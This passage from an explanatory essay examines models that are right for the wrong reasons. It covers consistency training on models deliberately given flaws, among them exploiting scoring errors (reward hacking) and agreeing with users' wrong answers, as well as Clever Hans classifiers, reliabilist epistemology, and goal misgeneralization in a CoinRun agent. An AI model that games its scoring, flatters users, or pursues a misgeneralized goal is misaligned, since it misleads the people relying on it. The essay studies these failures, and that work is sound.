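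Like group accuracy for classifiers, the second measure separates reasoning models with similar overall scores. But it applies only to what a model writes, and written reasoning doesn't always show what an answer depends on. Step-level feedback could therefore lead a model to write a sound solution to the pen problem, but this wouldn't establish that the model used that solution to reach its answer. Changing the number of pens would be a better test.

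### Training a model to agree with itself

Feedback on every step requires either people or a trained judge. Consistency training avoids this by teaching a model to give similar outputs for related prompts or repeated attempts, usually without human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they had deliberately trained to have particular flaws.

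One of the flaws was reliance on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have sentiment scores of 3 or 4, and the researchers reversed this relationship in the test data. Five of the methods make a model generate new answers, process or select them, and then train on the results. These methods had no systematic effect on this flaw. It weakened in 49.7% of 173 runs, and the average change for each method was less than four percentage points.

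Selecting answers by the model's confidence could help or harm, depending on how confidence relates to the cue. Suppose 60% of a model's answers follow the "ambiance" cue, and the method draws three answers and keeps the one in which the model is most confident. If confidence is unrelated to the cue, 60% of the selected answers will still follow it. If answers that follow the cue always get higher confidence, one will be selected whenever at least one of the three follows the cue, which happens in 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of cases. If they always get lower confidence, one will be selected only when all three follow the cue, which happens in 0.6³, or about 22%, of cases.

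Africa and Mani proved a general version of this result. But for most combinations of flaw and method, they found little relation between an answer's score and whether it showed the flaw, so selection could not explain most of the changes they observed. Training on a model's own answers also adds no independent information about which features should matter. If those answers follow the "ambiance" cue, the new training data will too.

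The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one of which contains something that tends to trigger the flaw. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains it to have similar internal activity on both, much as ActDiff did for pictures with shuffled backgrounds. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each flaw became weaker, followed by the average change in how often it occurred, in percentage points.

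| Flaw | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting errors in how a task is scored | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Broad harmful behaviour after narrow training | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

For the spurious correlation, the two methods' results go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time. BCT may have helped, but there isn't enough evidence in these runs to establish that. The large reductions in the first two rows show that both methods can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the mixed results on the spurious correlation can't simply be due to training that was too weak to have any effect.

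## Has a model that is right for the wrong reasons failed?

The horse-tag classifier is correct when it labels a picture of a horse "horse". It also did well by the only standard used in training, because relying on the tag lowered its loss. But the designers wanted a classifier that recognises horses by their appearance, and they didn't get one. People who disagree about whether such a model has failed may be judging different things: its answer, its loss, or whether the designers got the rule they wanted.

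### What is false in the tag classifier?

The classifier has learned only a link between the tag in the corner of a picture and a high score for "horse". That link holds in its training pictures, so it isn't clearly a false belief about horses. The classifier does give a false answer when the tag appears on something else, such as the sports car that researchers used to test it. But the clearest mistake was made by anyone who took its high test score as a measure of how well it recognised horses.

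The falsehood might also lie in an implicit prediction that tags will keep accompanying horses, but the training data can't refute that prediction in advance. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an extreme case of this problem, using the invented word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two statements imply different colors for emeralds after t.

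Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things. As Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, W. V. Quine tried to make this preference less arbitrary by appealing to evolution, which shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive. A network trained from scratch has no such history. If the tag and the horse always occur together, the labels give the network no reason to rely on the horse rather than the tag.

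### Is a correct answer enough?

A single correct answer is hard to call a failure, whatever produced it, because the user receives only the answer. A correct diagnosis is just as useful to a patient if the model got it from a label on the X-ray. But developers have to decide whether to use a model on cases nobody has checked yet, and one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) makes the same point about programs that learn to predict signals.

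A stronger version judges the process instead of the single answer. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high probability of producing true beliefs. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, notes that for someone who believes whatever a model outputs, this probability is the model's accuracy in the relevant situations. Reliabilists who write about computers don't consider a good test score enough, because accuracy often falls when people start using a model. They also look for a record of successful use, evidence of robustness, or support from experts.

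Vandenburgh objects that a model can be reliable without having much to do with its subject. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time. A reliabilist can reply that the model should also be reliable for patients who have the disease, and it is wrong about all of them. This reply works, but like group accuracy, it requires someone to decide which groups of cases matter.

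### Success that comes from skill

Many philosophers think success should come from ability. Ernest Sosa's example is an archer who shoots well. A gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back to the target. The shot is accurate and skilful, but it isn't accurate because of the skill. Sosa calls a performance "apt" when it succeeds because of skill, and he treats knowledge as a kind of apt belief.

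Sosa's account partly responds to Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one well-known example of this kind, someone reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14. The belief is true, and clocks are usually good evidence of the time, but the person is right only by luck. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies definitions of knowledge to language models, describes a similar account by Linda Zagzebski, in which reaching the truth by accident does not count as an act of intellectual virtue.

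Vandenburgh compares these cases with a COVID-19 classifier that relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders. The person reading the clock uses a good method and is unlucky that the clock has stopped, whereas the classifier's method itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer match in a hypothetical court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right more often than not, but the 80% figure has no direct connection to this crash, and most people would not hold the company liable on that basis alone.

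The archer is an imperfect comparison for a similar reason. The two gusts are unlikely to happen again, whereas the tag classifier will keep being right as long as the archive tags its horses. It is more like an archer whose arrows always hit because someone has put a strong magnet behind the target. The classifier's successes are not accidents, since its ability to detect tags explains them. That ability is the wrong one only because the designers wanted the classifier to recognise horses.

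*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) extends the idea of luck to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. This seems hasty, because the process that produced the action may still be a good one even if the explanation is wrong. A skilled cyclist, for example, may be unable to say how she keeps her balance.

Vandenburgh makes the demand for skill more precise by requiring that a belief be safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning it is true in all similar situations where one would still hold it. The belief based on the stopped clock is not safe, because the same reading would have been wrong a few minutes later. But the tag classifier's answers may be safe for some pictures. The tags came from an archive of horse photographs, so if the archive contains hardly anything else, a tagged picture that the classifier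 calls a horse could not easily have been something else. If the same photographer starts selling pictures of dogs, the answer is no longer safe, even though the classifier has not changed.

This problem also affects people, as a standard example shows. A driver passes through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. Her eyesight is as good there as anywhere else, but many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, because she could easily have looked at a fake. Whether an ability is good enough therefore seems to depend on where someone uses it.

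### Asthma and pneumonia

This leads to the view that whether a model has failed depends on the conditions in which people intend to use it. The best test of this view is the pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Ross and colleagues say it predicted readmission to hospital, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) says it predicted death. A separate case study in the same paper covered readmission.

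In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Patients with a high risk of dying would go to hospital, and the others would be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A simpler system, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana and colleagues say that this pattern was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. In a 2017 talk, Caruana added that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

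Invented figures show where the trouble lies.

| Patient | Risk of death with the usual care | Risk of death if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 30% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 15% |

A model trained on hospital records estimates pneumonia patients' risk of death under the care they received, and it is right that patients with asthma have the lower risk. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know each patient's risk if not admitted. The model's estimate is correct, but it is a mistake to use it for that decision.

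In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana likewise concluded that a model's correctness depends on how people will use it. The pneumonia model suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Ordinary testing could not have revealed the need for repair, because a model scores higher for predicting the benefits of that care.

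The project decided against the neural networks because they had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern found in the rules, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. For instance, they might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk for the same reason. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let the researchers change its weight by hand. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using the records of 9,847 patients, and it learned the pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more intensive care.

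Unlike the horse tag, which should have no effect on the answer, asthma is medically relevant and should raise the estimated need for care. An explanation penalty on asthma would push its weight towards zero, but the right weight for this purpose is positive. So "using the wrong feature" is too narrow a description of what can go wrong.

### Does it depend on the purpose?

Making "spurious" depend on purpose is controversial, because a definition that needs only the data would be convenient. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the class label in the training data but doesn't predict it. But the horse tag does predict the label in PASCAL VOC, and asthma does predict survival in the hospital records. To call either of them unpredictive, someone has to choose another set of pictures or patients to judge it by.

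The statistical definition, which calls a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, doesn't settle the question either. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthma led to intensive care, which led to fewer deaths. The link between asthma and survival was therefore arguably causal, but it would still have misled a hospital deciding whom to admit.

Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. It had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the X-ray, because the token's position differs slightly between hospitals. One could object that the token is irrelevant to pneumonia, that the model may fail at other hospitals, that no doctor would diagnose this way, or that a wrong diagnosis could harm someone. If the model were used only at the original hospitals, and they never changed their habits, the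 objection about other hospitals would disappear but the one about irrelevance would remain, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the model had failed.

Once someone has specified the question and the cases, whether the model answers well is a matter of fact, not taste. The more serious objection is that designers rarely specify the intended use in advance, so they could excuse almost any model afterwards by narrowing that use. The tag classifier would count as a success if its designers said they had only ever meant it for PASCAL pictures. To prevent this, they would have to state the intended conditions before testing, including foreseeable changes such as pictures from a different archive.

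Another objection is moral. Vandenburgh notes that people expect a decision that affects someone's life to rest on features relevant to that person's case. A patient might reasonably object to a diagnosis based on the position of a token, even if such diagnoses were usually correct. But that complaint is about how the hospital treats its patients, and it can be justified even when the model is accurate for its intended use.

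### Predictive features that mean nothing to people

Ross and colleagues require a model's rules to match what experts know. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that this standard is always right. It studies adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model give a wrong answer. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

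Many researchers had thought of such errors as the result of noise that the network had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes alter features that really do help to predict the class. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some positive ρ.

The feature is robust if it stays useful when someone makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.1 and these changes can lower that average by 0.3. The feature is then useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can lower the average to −0.2, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

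To test the idea, the researchers made small changes to training pictures so that a standard network misclassified each one, then relabelled each picture with the wrong class the network had chosen. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless did well on the original test pictures with their ordinary labels. It can't have learned this from the visible animals, so the small changes must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary pictures.

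Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Using such features is not an error by the standard of the loss. But the test pictures came from the same collection as the original training pictures, and the horse tag would also have passed such a test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the features would stay predictive under a distribution shift.

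Later work suggests that these features are a mixture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates those that accompany meaningful patterns, such as fine detail within a recognisable shape, from those that are artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network rather than use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that such cases exist.

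Buckner warns that a feature can predict well without being a real property of the thing in the picture. When he lived in Germany, flickering sunlight in a forest he cycled through reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern in his vision was then a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. We also can't dismiss a feature just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people.

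Buckner suggests asking what happens when someone intervenes. Taking medicine for the migraine would not change the forest, and cutting the tag out of a photograph doesn't change the horse. If scientists could use a feature to make a protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the feature was real. Buckner recognises that even this test reflects a purpose, because it matters most to people who want to control something. Someone who only wants to sort the archive's photographs can still use the tag.

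### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken goals

Some people would reject the question because they think a classifier only multiplies and adds numbers, and so has no beliefs or reasons that could be wrong. Šekrst and Geld give a careful version of this doubt in discussing an experiment on a language model. Researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English and back. They edited the English to say that even numbers are penalised rather than rewarded, then altered the activity to match, and the model's answers changed. The researchers took this as evidence of an underlying belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that it shows only that the internal state affects the choice, and that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

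They may well be right about the word "belief", but most of the criticism of Clever Hans predictors doesn't depend on it. Whether or not the classifier believes anything, its output depends on the tag and will be wrong when an image contains only one of the tag and the horse. Vandenburgh also avoids the issue, by asking whether a model's users, who certainly have beliefs, are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

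For systems that act, it is also important to separate beliefs from goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it.

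When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it could play competently, but it was doing the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent would get stuck or die.

Moving the coin makes the belief "the coin is at the right-hand end" false, but the goal "go right" can only differ from the designers' goal, because it makes no claim about the game. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has a false belief or the wrong goal, because an agent that had the coin as its goal but wrongly expected it at the end would also run to the right. This agent ran past coins in plain view, so the wrong goal is the more natural description.

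The agent's internal design provides better evidence. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic's error resembles a mistaken belief because an estimate of reward can be false, and this one was false when the end of the level had no coin and therefore no reward.

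The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The researchers changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave the highest value to standing just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic should have stopped there, but the actor went straight through all 114 times. Correcting the critic's estimate would therefore not necessarily have corrected the actor.

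Some test runs also resemble the shot of Sosa's archer. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still got the coin in 59.1% of test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes probably depended on where the coin happened to be. In training, however, running to the right worked every time, and not by luck, because the coin was always at the end.

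The remedy, as for many classifiers, was to include counterexamples in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Someone who denies that a classifier has beliefs may also deny that this agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean a pattern of behaviour, and they propose testing for it by comparing how probable the agent's moves would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability of pursuing a goal as 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised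 a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical for a game as large as CoinRun, and it depends on which goals the researchers consider possible.
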